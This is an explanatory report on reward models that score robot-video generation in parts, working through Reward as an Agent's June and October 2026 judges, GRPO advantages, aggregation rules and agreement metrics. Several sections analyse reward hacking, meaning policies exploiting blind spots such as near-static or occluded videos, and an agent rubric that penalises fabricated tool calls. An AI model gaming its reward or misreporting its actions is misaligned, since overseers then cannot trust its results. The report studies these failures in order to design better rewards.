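# Reward models that score a task in parts: planning, grounding and outcome

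## What it means to score a task in parts

A reward model gives a numerical score to a model's behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains that model, called the policy, to earn higher scores. The policy may write text, choose a robot's actions or generate video. Most reward models give each attempt one overall score. Others score several aspects of it, such as whether the steps suit the task, whether it involves the right objects and whether it reached the goal, and combine these component scores into one reward. The scores usually come from a judge, meaning a language model or vision-language model prompted or trained to assess behaviour.

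A policy might receive a camera frame and the instruction "put the red cup on the shelf", then generate a video of a robot arm carrying it out. (A model that predicts what a camera will see next is called a world model.) If a reward model scores the video 0.8 out of 1, the arm may have done the job in slightly blurred footage, or it may have put a blue cup on the shelf in footage sharp and smooth enough to raise the score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes four situations in which the usual signs of success don't reliably indicate success. In this example, the gripper might go through the motions without moving the cup, the cup might end up in the wrong place, it might reach the shelf and then fall off, or the camera might not show the shelf at the end. A single score doesn't show which of these happened.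 When Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, none signalled that the decisive view was missing.

### How a reward changes a policy

Many of the systems that use such rewards train the policy by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a language model mathematics. The policy makes several attempts at the same task. The reward model scores each one, and the training rule converts the scores into advantages:

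$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of it. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

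Suppose the policy generates four videos for the cup instruction, and a judge gives each one overall mark (the numbers are invented):

- A, the arm puts the red cup on the shelf, in slightly blurred footage: 0.6
- B, the arm lifts the red cup and sets it back down on the table: 0.4
- C, the arm puts a blue cup on the shelf, in sharp footage: 0.8
- D, the arm barely moves: 0.2

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 and −1.34. The algorithm works correctly, but the scores are wrong, so training pushes the policy hardest towards the video with the wrong cup.

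Because the formula divides by the spread of the marks, marks of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Trivial variations in a judge's marks can therefore affect the policy as strongly as real differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias towards questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

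The other property is that the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, since every attempt sits at the average. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the update. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest for an even split and zero when all attempts pass or all fail. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards the unanimous groups.

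### Planning, grounding and outcome

A planning score measures whether the steps suit the task. If the task is to put a red cup on a shelf, suitable steps are to reach for the cup, grip it, lift it, carry it to the shelf and let go. A video model doesn't write down a plan, so the judge has to infer the steps from the frames. A grounding score measures whether the behaviour involves the objects, places and details in the instruction, such as the red cup and the shelf. An outcome score measures whether the red cup is on the shelf at the end.

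An attempt can score well on some of the three parts and badly on others. If the cup slips from the gripper at the last moment, planning and grounding are good and the outcome is bad. In generated video, the outcome can also be good when planning and grounding are bad, because a cup can appear on the shelf without the arm having carried it there. An outcome score alone would reward the cup that appears and give nothing for the one that slips. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of training language-model agents on final answers only, because an attempt that goes wrong at its last step counts as a total failure. Video judges often add scores for realism or image quality, since realistic footage can still show a failed task.

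For a policy that uses software tools, grounding means staying faithful to what the tools returned. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of paired trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and written reasoning. Their planning rubric gives the lowest score to any trajectory in which the policy claims a tool call it never made or attributes facts to a tool that were not in its output. The planning score therefore includes a grounding check, so it helps to look up what a component measures before comparing it with another of the same name.

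"Planning" can also refer to how the judge plans its own evaluation. In *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the judge plans by taking a rough view of the whole video and deciding which aspects deserve priority. A judge can do this carefully without ever checking whether the robot's steps made sense. In this report, "planning score" always means a score for the policy's steps.

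### Agent-based and hierarchical designs

An agent-based reward model works in several steps, gathers evidence or calls tools, and can revise its assessment before it gives a score. For the cup video, it might extract the frames around the grasp, check the cup's colour, look at the last frame and then reconsider its initial assessment. The term is easy to confuse with a reward model *for* agents. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a language model to predict how promising a web-shopping or household agent's current position is, but that model does not act as an agent itself.

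"Hierarchical" has two senses. A staged judge checks basic conditions first and moves on to harder questions only for videos that meet them. The hierarchy can also be a tree of criteria, in which a broad question such as "did the robot do what it was told?" splits into narrower ones, such as whether the cup is the right one, is on the right shelf and is still standing. The answers to the narrower questions then determine the answer to the broad one. A judge can be both agent-based and hierarchical, as the one in Reward as an Agent is, in the staged sense.

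### Combining the scores

GRPO needs one number per attempt, so something has to merge the component scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$. The rule that does it is the aggregation. A weighted sum adds them up, with a weight $w_k$ for each:

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

A minimum takes the worst score and ignores the rest:

$$R = \min_k s_k$$

A gate withholds credit when a required condition fails:

$$R = g\sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad g = 1 \text{ if the condition holds, otherwise } g = c \text{ with } 0 \le c < 1$$

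If $c = 0$, the attempt gets no credit. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of stricter rule to label their trajectories. The worst unsafe episode determines the safety label, as in a minimum. A fabricated tool result forces the lowest planning mark, however good the rest is, as in a gate.

Here are the four cup videos again, with invented component scores, equal weights, and a gate that sets the score to zero unless the arm picks up the red cup.

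| Video | Planning | Grounding | Outcome | Weighted sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, red cup on shelf | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, red cup back on table | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, blue cup on shelf | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D, arm barely moves | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules now rank A highest. They differ when A is missing, which will usually be the case early in training. If a second video like D replaces A, the weighted sum gives rewards of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the wrong-cup video gets an advantage of +1 even though every attempt in the group failed. Under the minimum, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. The gate reinforces only B, which is probably what a designer would want, but it relies on the judge correctly identifying which cup the arm picked up. If the judge gets this wrong, a good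 attempt can lose its whole reward.

The weighted sum has the longest history of the three. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole outputs and a reward model learns one score from their preferences. Some researchers had already trained separate models for separate qualities, but still gave the policy a single combined reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. In their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, annotators marked which part of a long answer had which fault, and each kind of fault had its own reward model: irrelevance or repetition for each part of a sentence, factual error for each sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. The policy received each score at the point in the text where it applied, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Annotators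 preferred its answers to those of a policy trained on overall preferences by a modest margin, rating them better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

When Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time, the policy took shortcuts that the missing model had penalized and another model rewarded. Without the relevance model, the policy copied out the source passages, so the answers grew about three quarters longer and the completeness score rose sharply. Without the factuality model, the answers became direct, short and often invented, and the relevance score rose to its highest level.

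### Measuring agreement with people

A judge is useful as a reward only if its verdicts agree with the ones people would give. Researchers measure this agreement in several ways, which are not interchangeable. Accuracy is the share of attempts to which the judge and a human give the same label, such as success or failure. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the attempt that the human preferred, and random guessing gets 50%. Wu and colleagues' completeness model reached 70.9% pairwise accuracy, and their overall-preference model reached 57.2%. They take the gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge, but each model was tested against a different set of human labels, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

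Rank correlation compares whole orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's ρ correlates the ranks. Kendall's τ counts the pairs in the same order, subtracts those in the opposite order and divides by the total, so without ties a pairwise accuracy of 75% is a τ of 0.5. Since GRPO compares attempts at the same task, only the correlation within a task matters. Across a mixed set of tasks, a judge can do well just by recognising which tasks are easy. The choice of reference ordering also matters. Robotics researchers often check that a score rises with the frame order of a successful demonstration, but Liang and colleagues object that any score that grows with time would pass.

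Chance-corrected agreement asks how far two raters agree beyond what their habits would produce anyway. The common version is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset on which a raw agreement of 0.80 came to a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts the kappa near 0.48 for raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The chance rate of one third that the paper gives cannot explain so steep a drop, though: with it the formula turns 0.80 into 0.70, and a kappa of 0.48 would need chance agreement above 0.6. People do not agree perfectly with one another either. Two annotators checking the labels of Wang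 and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.86 on safety refusals but only 0.71 on complex planning.

Raw accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If 10 of 100 cup videos show a success, a judge that fails every video is 90% accurate but useless as a reward, because every attempt gets the same score. A second judge might pass 90% of successes (its sensitivity) and correctly fail 70% of failures (its specificity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these rates as an illustration. This judge would be 72% accurate, less than the first, and would pass 9 successes and 27 failures. The policy would appear to succeed 36% of the time, and three quarters of the passes would be mistakes.

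Kappa ranks these two judges correctly, at 0.28 and 0, but it changes with the base rate too. If half the videos were successes, the 0.28 would become 0.60 with no change in the judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this objection and argues for averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives the two judges 80% and 50% at any base rate. That average doesn't show the number of false passes, which make up most of what training reinforces when a policy rarely succeeds.

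### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at the task that the reward was meant to measure. Li and colleagues write a strict form of it as a pair of inequalities:

$$J(\pi_{\text{hack}}) > J(\pi_{\text{intended}}) \quad\text{while}\quad \text{TaskEval}(\pi_{\text{hack}}) \ll \text{TaskEval}(\pi_{\text{intended}})$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and TaskEval is its true performance. The hacking policy has a higher $J$ than one that does the task as intended, but a much lower TaskEval. This can happen without any intent. For example, if videos with blue cups happen to score well, GRPO makes them more common.

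Agreement with people on a fixed set of videos does not prove that a reward model is safe to train against. The videos show the mistakes policies were making when the set was collected, but training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, including behaviour too rare to appear in the test. A policy can also hack the reward while getting better at its task. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a robot policy against a fixed, learned reward raised its success rate but also made it handle the wrong object more often.

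## A staged judge for robot videos: Reward as an Agent, June 2026

The first version of Reward as an Agent, from June 2026, introduced a judge specifically for robot videos. Li and colleagues built it after trying to train robot world models with two general-purpose video reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They used DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image and video generators. The rewards fluctuated within a narrow range, the videos barely improved, and some flawed videos scored well. Li and colleagues substantially redesigned the judge in October.

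### The two rewards it was meant to replace

Both existing reward models score videos in parts. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, VideoReward, which Li and colleagues call by its project name, VideoAlign. Annotators chose the better of two videos made from the same text prompt, or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Liu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on 182,000 of these comparisons to score each video on all three. On new pairs, excluding ties, the model picked the video that people preferred 76% of the time for visual quality, 75% for motion quality and 72% for text alignment.

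The training prompts covered animals, food, vehicles and five other everyday categories, but not robot manipulation, and none of the three scores measures whether a task was completed. The model also computes its visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt. Liu and colleagues chose this order so that a video's visual score would not change with the prompt. In a robot video, sharp footage of the wrong cup therefore gets the same visual and motion scores as sharp footage of the right one. Only the text alignment score can reflect the mistake, and it counts for a third of an equally weighted average.

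Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see the videos getting worse. They used VideoReward to compare videos from one variant of their training method with the original model's. The variant won 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 91% on motion, but only 28% on text alignment. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) reports suspected reward hacking with the same reward model when its scores were weighted equally. Halving the weights on visual and motion quality made the gains more stable.

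UnifiedReward-Flex, by contrast, is a vision-language model that Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained to compare two images or videos made from the same prompt, as described in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. For video, it starts with three fixed dimensions (match to the prompt, visual quality and cinematography) and writes narrower criteria under each to suit the prompt. It can add a dimension for action and physics if the scene involves a lot of movement and contact. It picks a winner on each dimension and then an overall winner, so its hierarchy is a tree of criteria. Li and colleagues use it differently, reporting its output as marks out of 5 for the alignment, physics and style of single videos.

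### Four ways for a flawed video to score well

Li and colleagues sort the flawed videos into four patterns. In the first, blur, shadow or an obstruction hides physical defects. In the second, the robot hardly moves, so it has little chance to make visible mistakes. In the third, the background is simplified, which makes it easier to generate. In the fourth, the video appears to match the prompt but breaks physical laws. They illustrate each pattern with one video and highlight one of its scores.

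| Pattern | Instruction | Highlighted score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Move two cans to opposite sides of a tray | VideoAlign visual quality, 0.79 of 1 | Motion 0.56, text alignment 0.35 |
| Near-static motion | Hold a sofa cushion and adjust it slightly | UnifiedReward-Flex alignment, 2.76 of 5 | Physics 3.47, style 2.71 |
| Simplified background | Move a green object towards a tray in a workshop | VideoAlign visual quality, 0.80 of 1 | Motion 0.38, text alignment 0.76 |
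| Broken physics | Open the lid of a cardboard tissue box | UnifiedReward-Flex physics, 3.0 of 5 | Alignment 1, style 2 |

The other scores weaken some of these examples. The video of the cans scores 0.35 for text alignment and averages 0.57 over the three scores. The tissue-box video has the lowest possible alignment score and averages 2 out of 5. In both cases one score didn't reflect a problem but another was low, so the harm depends on how the training run combined the scores. The cushion example is weaker still, because its highlighted score is below the middle of the scale and the prompt describes only "slight adjustments" by one arm while the other stays still. A nearly motionless video comes close to matching that.

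The simplified background is the most convincing case. The prompt describes equipment and tools around the workshop, and the text alignment score should fall when they are missing, but it is 0.76.

Li and colleagues also don't give the score of a good video for any of the four instructions. GRPO compares attempts at the same instruction, so a score of 0.79 does harm only if a better attempt scores lower. The score can't be judged high or low on its own, because VideoAlign was trained on comparisons and such models have no natural zero point. If the policy had been learning to exploit the rewards, one would expect them to climb during training, but they didn't. The examples therefore show blind spots that a policy could exploit, but they don't show that this policy did.

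Evidence from video editing makes the near-static pattern more credible. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), fine-tuning against a composite reward cut motion by 61% but improved a standard measure of how well the video matches the text. Directly optimising the generator's internal representation of the video against the same reward cut motion by 55%. On pairs that tested whether a reward detects suppressed or faked motion, a motion-quality score agreed with the human majority only 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually gave the higher score to the video that people rejected. A reward with a separate input for changes between frames agreed 87% of the time, and using it in place of the composite kept motion near its original level.

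### How the June judge works

The judge starts with a planning step. It takes a rough look at the whole video, sorts it into a coarse quality level and decides which aspects need the most attention. It then works through four stages in a fixed order:

1. Visual quality, or whether the footage is clear enough and free of obvious defects.
2. Instruction following, or whether the robot does what the prompt describes.
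3. Task completion, or whether it reaches the goal.
4. Physical compliance, or whether the events could happen in the real world.

A video must meet each stage's threshold before the later stages count. Of the four stages, instruction following is the closest to a grounding score, though it also covers some of what a planning score would measure. Task completion is an outcome score, and neither of the older rewards has a fixed score for completion.

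The thresholds work as gates, so a video that fails at instruction following gets no reward from later stages. The stages can also act as a curriculum. Early in training, when every attempt fails the task, the attempts may still differ in visual quality, which would give GRPO differences in reward to train on. Once all the attempts look good, those differences have to come from the later stages.

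The order of the stages also affects the reward, as the cup videos can illustrate. Suppose each stage is worth a quarter of the reward, the threshold is 0.6 everywhere, and a video keeps the marks it has earned up to and including the stage at which it fails. (Li and colleagues' example logs don't include their thresholds, so these numbers and this rule are invented.) Video A shows the red cup going onto the shelf in slightly blurred footage. It gets 0.55 for visual quality and stops there with a reward of 0.14. Video C shows a blue cup in sharp footage. It gets 0.95 for visual quality and 0.3 for instruction following, and stops with 0.31, so the video with the wrong cup earns more. Lowering the visual threshold slightly, to 0.5, would reverse the ranking, because A would go on to the other stages and, with marks of 0.9 in each, earn 0.81.

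Because the judge checks visual quality first, two of the four hacking patterns, near-static videos and simplified backgrounds, are likely to pass the first stage. A robot video model usually begins from a real camera frame, so a video that hardly departs from that frame will look clean. A simplified background leaves fewer objects to distort. If the more ambitious attempts in the group come out blurred, the near-static video may get the highest reward unless the instruction and completion stages mark it down.

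The last stage checks physical compliance, and it has to catch errors such as a cup that appears on the shelf without the arm having carried it. Success in the earlier stages does little to predict the result of this one. In *Dream.exe* (2026), four annotators rated generated robot videos from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the ratings for physical plausibility had a correlation of −0.03 with measured task success. Variants of one robot-specific model, CosmosPolicy, looked stable and physically plausible but often didn't do the task. *RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judges of robot videos, has people rate physical adherence and instruction alignment separately because current generators can do well on one and badly on the other. These results support scoring physics and completion separately, but they also make it harder to use one score to correct a mistake in the other.

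Within a stage, the judge votes over several sub-criteria. Voting works best when the votes are on the same question and their errors are independent. Five such votes, each right 80% of the time, give a majority that is right 94% of the time. But sub-criteria are separate questions, and one model looking at the same frames will tend to repeat its mistakes. If each sub-criterion counted as one vote, a video showing the right gripper, the right object and a firm grasp could pass by majority even though the cup ended up on the wrong shelf.

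The last step is reflection, in which the judge goes back over its own assessment and can revise it before giving the final score.

Li and colleagues published four of the judge's logs as examples, and these show that reflection can leave inconsistencies in place. In two of them, the planning step rates the video "Excellent", although later stages find faults. This may be reasonable if the early rating mainly concerns the picture, but then the rating is weak evidence about the task. In another log, parts of the assessment contradict each other on whether a radish has been peeled. Reflection should remove such a contradiction, since the judge could find it by rereading its own text, without rewatching the video.

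### More than 20 rounds of manual auditing

Li and colleagues developed the design over more than 20 rounds of manual auditing, in which people checked the judge's assessments for mistakes and the team revised the judge accordingly. This is slow, but it is a reasonable way to find errors that an average score would hide. For example, a judge might describe a grasp that never happened and still correctly conclude that the task failed, because it failed for another reason. A person who compares the explanation with the video can notice this.

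Each round of audits fits the prompts and thresholds more closely to the faults that the auditors have seen. If a later test includes the same videos, or others from the same generator and similar tasks, the judge's agreement with people will therefore be higher than it would be on new material. An audit also can't cover a trick that the policy hasn't yet learned.

The prompts may have added to the problem. In the four hacking examples, they read like captions of successful recordings. The cushion prompt says that the left arm "has successfully accomplished" the grasp, so a judge that reads it before watching the video is told to expect success.

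### The human-agreement test

Li and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with human ones on videos they generated with Kairos-3.0-Robot, using 100 instructions from AgiBotWorld-Beta, a public collection of robot recordings. They give no margins of error, but if each percentage is based on 100 videos, Wilson's formula for a proportion gives the 95% intervals in the last column.

| Part of the assessment | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
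|---|---|---|
| The judge's own planning | 98% | 93–99% |
| Visual quality | 96% | 90–98% |
| Instruction following | 90% | 83–94% |
| Task completion | 87% | 79–92% |
| Physical compliance | 82% | 73–88% |
| Overall | 91% | 84–95% |

The 98% applies to the judge's own planning step and doesn't measure whether the judge can tell a good sequence of robot actions from a bad one. Among the four stages, agreement is highest for visual quality, which general video rewards already cover. It is lowest for completion and physics, the two that Li and colleagues most needed to add. Both are clearly below visual quality, but the gap between them is within the margin of error.

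The overall figure is higher than three of the four stage figures, so the judge must sometimes reach the right verdict while getting a part wrong. If people and the judge assessed all 100 videos on every part, they disagreed about physics on 18 videos and about the overall verdict on 9. Even if all 9 overall disagreements were among those 18, the judge was right overall but wrong on physics for at least 9 videos.

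One can also ask how often the whole assessment was right. If the five agreements were independent, multiplying them gives

$$0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.90 \times 0.87 \times 0.82 \approx 0.60$$

so all five parts would be right on about 60 of the 100 videos. They are unlikely to be truly independent, since a blurred video makes everything harder to judge. Without that assumption the number could be anywhere from 53, if no two errors fell on the same video, to 82, if the other errors all fell on videos with a physics error. Even the best case is below 91.

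A wrong physics score may not matter much for a single verdict, because another mistake can cancel it or the error can be too small to change the result. It matters more in training, where the policy can learn to produce more of the videos in which nothing else cancels the error.

### What the 91% leaves open

Li and colleagues don't report several facts needed to interpret the 91%, including how they compared the overall scores. Two numerical rewards rarely match exactly, so they must have used some rule for counting them as agreeing. They could have required that both be passing scores, that both fall in the same coarse level, or that they differ by less than some margin. A loose margin would make 91% much easier to reach.

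The published figures also don't show what share of the videos completed their task, which affects how to interpret the 87% agreement on completion. If half did, according to both the people and the judge, that agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which is good. If only 10% did, kappa would be 0.28, and a judge that marked every video as a failure would have agreed with the people 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

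Reward as an Agent also doesn't report the direction of the judge's errors. In some of the 18 disagreements about physics, the judge may have failed videos that people passed. Those errors slow training because good attempts go unrewarded. The opposite errors are the dangerous ones, because the judge rewards impossible events. A judge with 82% agreement could be quite safe or easy to exploit, depending on the proportion of each kind of error.

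Li and colleagues also don't say how many annotators there were, whether they worked independently or how often they agreed with one another. Without the agreement rate, readers can't tell whether the judge's 82% on physics is a weakness or close to the best that people manage. *RoboProbe* (2026) reports that two annotators independently labelled 761 generated robot videos for five types of physical violation. Those videos came from five generators, and the 800 in *RoboJudge* came from ten. The June test used only one, which the Kairos team developed along with the judge. A judge refined on the typical faults of one generator may miss those of another.

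The test has only 100 videos for 100 instructions, so it also gives little information about how well the judge ranks attempts at the same instruction, which is what GRPO needs. Such attempts are often alike because the same policy made them from the same first frame, and a judge that recognises obvious successes and failures may still not be able to tell which of two near misses came closer. The 72–76% that Liu and colleagues report for VideoAlign comes from choosing between two videos of the same prompt, so the June judge's 91% is not evidence that it is better than VideoAlign.

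Finally, the test has no single-score baseline. Li and colleagues could have asked the same underlying model for one overall mark for each of the same 100 videos. If those marks had agreed with people 75% of the time, that would have been strong evidence that the stages, votes and reflection help, but at 90% the improvement would have been well within the margin of error.

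## The redesigned judge: evidence checks and a failure gate, October 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced most of the June judge, dropping its planning step, staged thresholds and voting over sub-criteria. The new judge gathers evidence about the video, scores three components, combines the scores with a fixed formula and applies a gate that can cancel the whole reward. It is more fully agent-based than the June judge because it calls other models as tools and goes back to the frames. It no longer scores in a staged hierarchy, so a blurred video can now earn credit for completing its task.

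### Describing the video before checking the task

The judge starts with an observer, a model that sees 32 frames of the video but not the instruction, so it can't copy details from the instruction into its description. One of the June logs shows why this is useful. The instruction asked for a yellow toy car. The planning step, which had access to the instruction, described a "smooth, precise grasp of the toy car" and rated the video "Excellent". A later check found that the car was brown. An observer that hasn't seen the instruction has no reason to assume the car is yellow.

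The number of frames also matters. In the June logs, the checks on picture quality and instruction following refer to only four frames, while those on physics refer to about 40. If the frames are evenly spaced and include the first and last, four frames can miss an event that lasts almost a third of the video. With 32 frames, the longest event that can be missed lasts about 3% of the video, which is still long enough for a cup to jump from the table into the gripper.

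An observer without the instruction may also leave out details that matter to the task. It may write "a cup" without giving the colour, or describe the arm at length and not mention the shelf. The judge therefore inspects the frames again, using a list of requirements that it draws up from the instruction and then freezes. For the cup video, the requirements might be that the arm grips the red cup, carries it to the shelf and leaves it standing there.

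Freezing the list prevents the judge from changing its standard to suit the video. The June judge changed its standard. In one log, its reflection step marked a video down because a white book mentioned in the prompt was missing from the background. In two others, the reflection step concluded that the task specified no fixed background items, although both prompts describe the background in detail and the judge's first check had just compared the background with the instruction.

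GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a standard that shifts between attempts adds noise. If the judge requires the white book in some attempts and not in others, part of the difference in reward is unrelated to the policy. A frozen list removes this noise only if all attempts at the same instruction share it, because a judge that writes a new list for each video can still interpret the instruction in different ways.

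### Motion tracking and prediction surprise

In June, Li and colleagues avoided conventional computer-vision measures such as object detection and trajectory overlap, which they considered too shallow for judging robot tasks. The October judge uses two specialised vision models alongside its language model. The reward formula has no separate term for either vision model, so they can affect the reward only through the judge's assessment.

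The first, CoTracker3, takes a video and a set of chosen points and estimates where each point is in every frame, as *Animal Pose Labeling Using General-Purpose Point Trackers* (2025) explains. It computes a map of visual features for each frame and describes each point by the square of features around it, at several scales. If the chosen points are on the gripper and the cup, both sets rise together in a real lift. If the gripper makes the lifting motion without the cup, only the gripper's points rise. In a near-static video, hardly any points move.

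Tracking is only useful if the tracker follows the right point. *Animal Pose Labeling Using General-Purpose Point Trackers* reports that CoTracker3 was unreliable on animal videos without further training, possibly because good annotations are scarce for many species. The paper's method fine-tunes the tracker on each video. Generated robot footage could cause a different problem because objects in it can melt, merge or vanish, and a lost point may then look like a moving object.

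The second tool, WMReward, measures how far a video departs from what a world model would predict. It comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. They use V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts a compressed representation of future frames instead of their pixels. A window slides along the video. At each position, V-JEPA 2 sees the first frames in the window and predicts the representation of the remaining ones. It then encodes the whole window, including the frames it had to predict, and the two representations are compared by the angle between them:

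$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\left(1-\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\right)$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the predicted representation of the later frames at position $k$, $z_k$ is the representation of the frames in the video, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of positions. $S$ is the average surprise, and a low value suggests plausible physics.

Yuan and colleagues tested the surprise measure by using it to pick the best of 16 generated videos. They scored the picks on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that compares each video with a recording of what happened next in the real scene. When the video generator MAGI-1 started from a single image, selection by surprise raised its score from 29.8 to 36.6. Selection by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL raised it only to 30.2, and selection by the older Qwen2.5-VL lowered it to 25.0. For OpenAI's Sora 2, selection by surprise raised the score from 42.3 to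 46.4, while Qwen3-VL raised it to 42.5.

This is good evidence that prediction surprise picks up physical errors that a general vision-language judge misses. Physics was also the June judge's weakest score, at 82% agreement with people. But a video in which nothing moves is very easy to predict, so surprise used alone could favour the near-static videos that the judge is supposed to catch. Pairing it with the tracker is therefore sensible. Surprise may also miss errors of weight or friction, which matter when a gripper lifts a cup but can be hard to see in a video. It also doesn't detect when a video shows the wrong object, because a blue cup that moves naturally is as predictable as a red one.

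### Auditing the assessment

An audit then checks the assessment for faults, and the judge has up to three rounds to repair them. This replaces the reflection step in the June design. In two of the four June logs, that step gave a comment on the camera viewpoint where its reasoning about the target object should have been, and kept its verdict on the object without giving a reason. An audit that checks for evidence behind each verdict could catch this.

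Repairs help most when the evidence is right but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the judge mistakes a brown car for a yellow one, its assessment can be consistent and still be wrong. Rereading the text won't correct that error, but checking the frames again or using a separate tool may.

Repairs also take time. With the June training settings, the policy generated 16 videos for each of 16 prompts per iteration, so the judge scored 256 videos. Li and colleagues ran the June judge, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, on 16 GPUs and described reward scoring as a major bottleneck. At the same scale, three repairs per video would add 768 rounds per iteration.

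### The reward formula

The October judge scores the task ($T$), physics ($P$) and visuals ($V$), and combines them as follows:

$$R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)$$

Each component has fixed levels. Partial progress gives $T = 0.45$, major physical defects give $P = 0.25$ and major visual defects give $V = 0.3$. $T$ is mainly an outcome score, though it gives credit for an unfinished task. The formula has no separate planning or grounding score, so a grounding error such as picking up the wrong cup lowers the reward only if the judge counts it against the task requirements.

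The physics score is used twice, once in the weighted sum and again in the factor that multiplies the sum. That factor is 1 for perfect physics and 0.5 for the worst. The table shows the effect on five kinds of video. The last column assumes that the gate cancels the reward for a failed task and doesn't change the other rewards.

| Video | $T$ | $P$ | $V$ | Formula | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
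| Task completed, clean footage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial progress, clean footage | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Task completed, major physical defects | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Partial progress, major physical and visual defects | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total failure, clean footage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under the staged design, a slightly blurred video of a completed task could stop at the first threshold and score lower than a sharp video of the wrong cup. The new formula fixes this by giving visuals a small weight, so a completed task with plausible physics scores 0.93 even with major visual defects.

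The double weight on physics also ranks the second and third rows sensibly, since a physically plausible attempt that gets partway scores higher than one that reaches the goal by breaking physical laws. But if the cup appears on the shelf from nowhere and the judge gives $T = 1$, $P = 0$ and $V = 1$, the formula still gives 0.40, which is more than the score for the messy but genuine progress in the fourth row.

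The last two rows show a more serious problem. Without the gate, a total failure that looks clean earns 0.30, while partial progress with major physical and visual defects earns about 0.25. The physical defects alone are enough to cause this, because perfectly clean footage in the fourth row would raise its reward only to 0.29.

GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong training signal in the wrong direction. Suppose the arm never touches the cup in two of four attempts, but the footage is clean. In the other two, it lifts the cup partway, with major defects. The rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the two failures an advantage of +1 and the two attempts that made progress an advantage of −1. The policy learns to leave the cup alone, which is the near-static pattern Li and colleagues found under the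 older rewards.

### The failure gate

The gate marks each video as invalid, zero or graded. A graded video keeps the reward from the formula, while a zero result sets the reward to 0. In the example above, the rewards become 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the advantages change sign. In one of the seven worked examples in the October version, the gate changes a score of 0.280 to zero.

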